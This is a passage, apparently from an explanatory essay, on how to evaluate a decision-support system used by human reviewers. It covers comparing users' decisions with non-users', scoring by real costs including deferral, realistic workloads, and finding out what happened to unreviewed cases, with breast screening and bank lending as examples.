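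An evaluation therefore has to compare the final decisions of people who use the system with those of similar people who don't. It should record whether each person accepted, rejected or deferred the case, and score the results using the losses that matter to the organisation, including those from deferring. A score based on accuracy alone would give a needless scan the same weight as a missed cancer, or leave the scan out.

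The test should also match working conditions. Reviewers should have as many cases as they would at work, because their accuracy may fall when they are busy. The cases should be the mix that the system would send them, which is harder than average. Someone also has to find out what happened to the cases that nobody reviewed. In breast screening, this means waiting for the cancers that appear between screening rounds. It is harder for a bank, which never learns whether the applicants it rejected would have repaid unless it approves a few of them at random.
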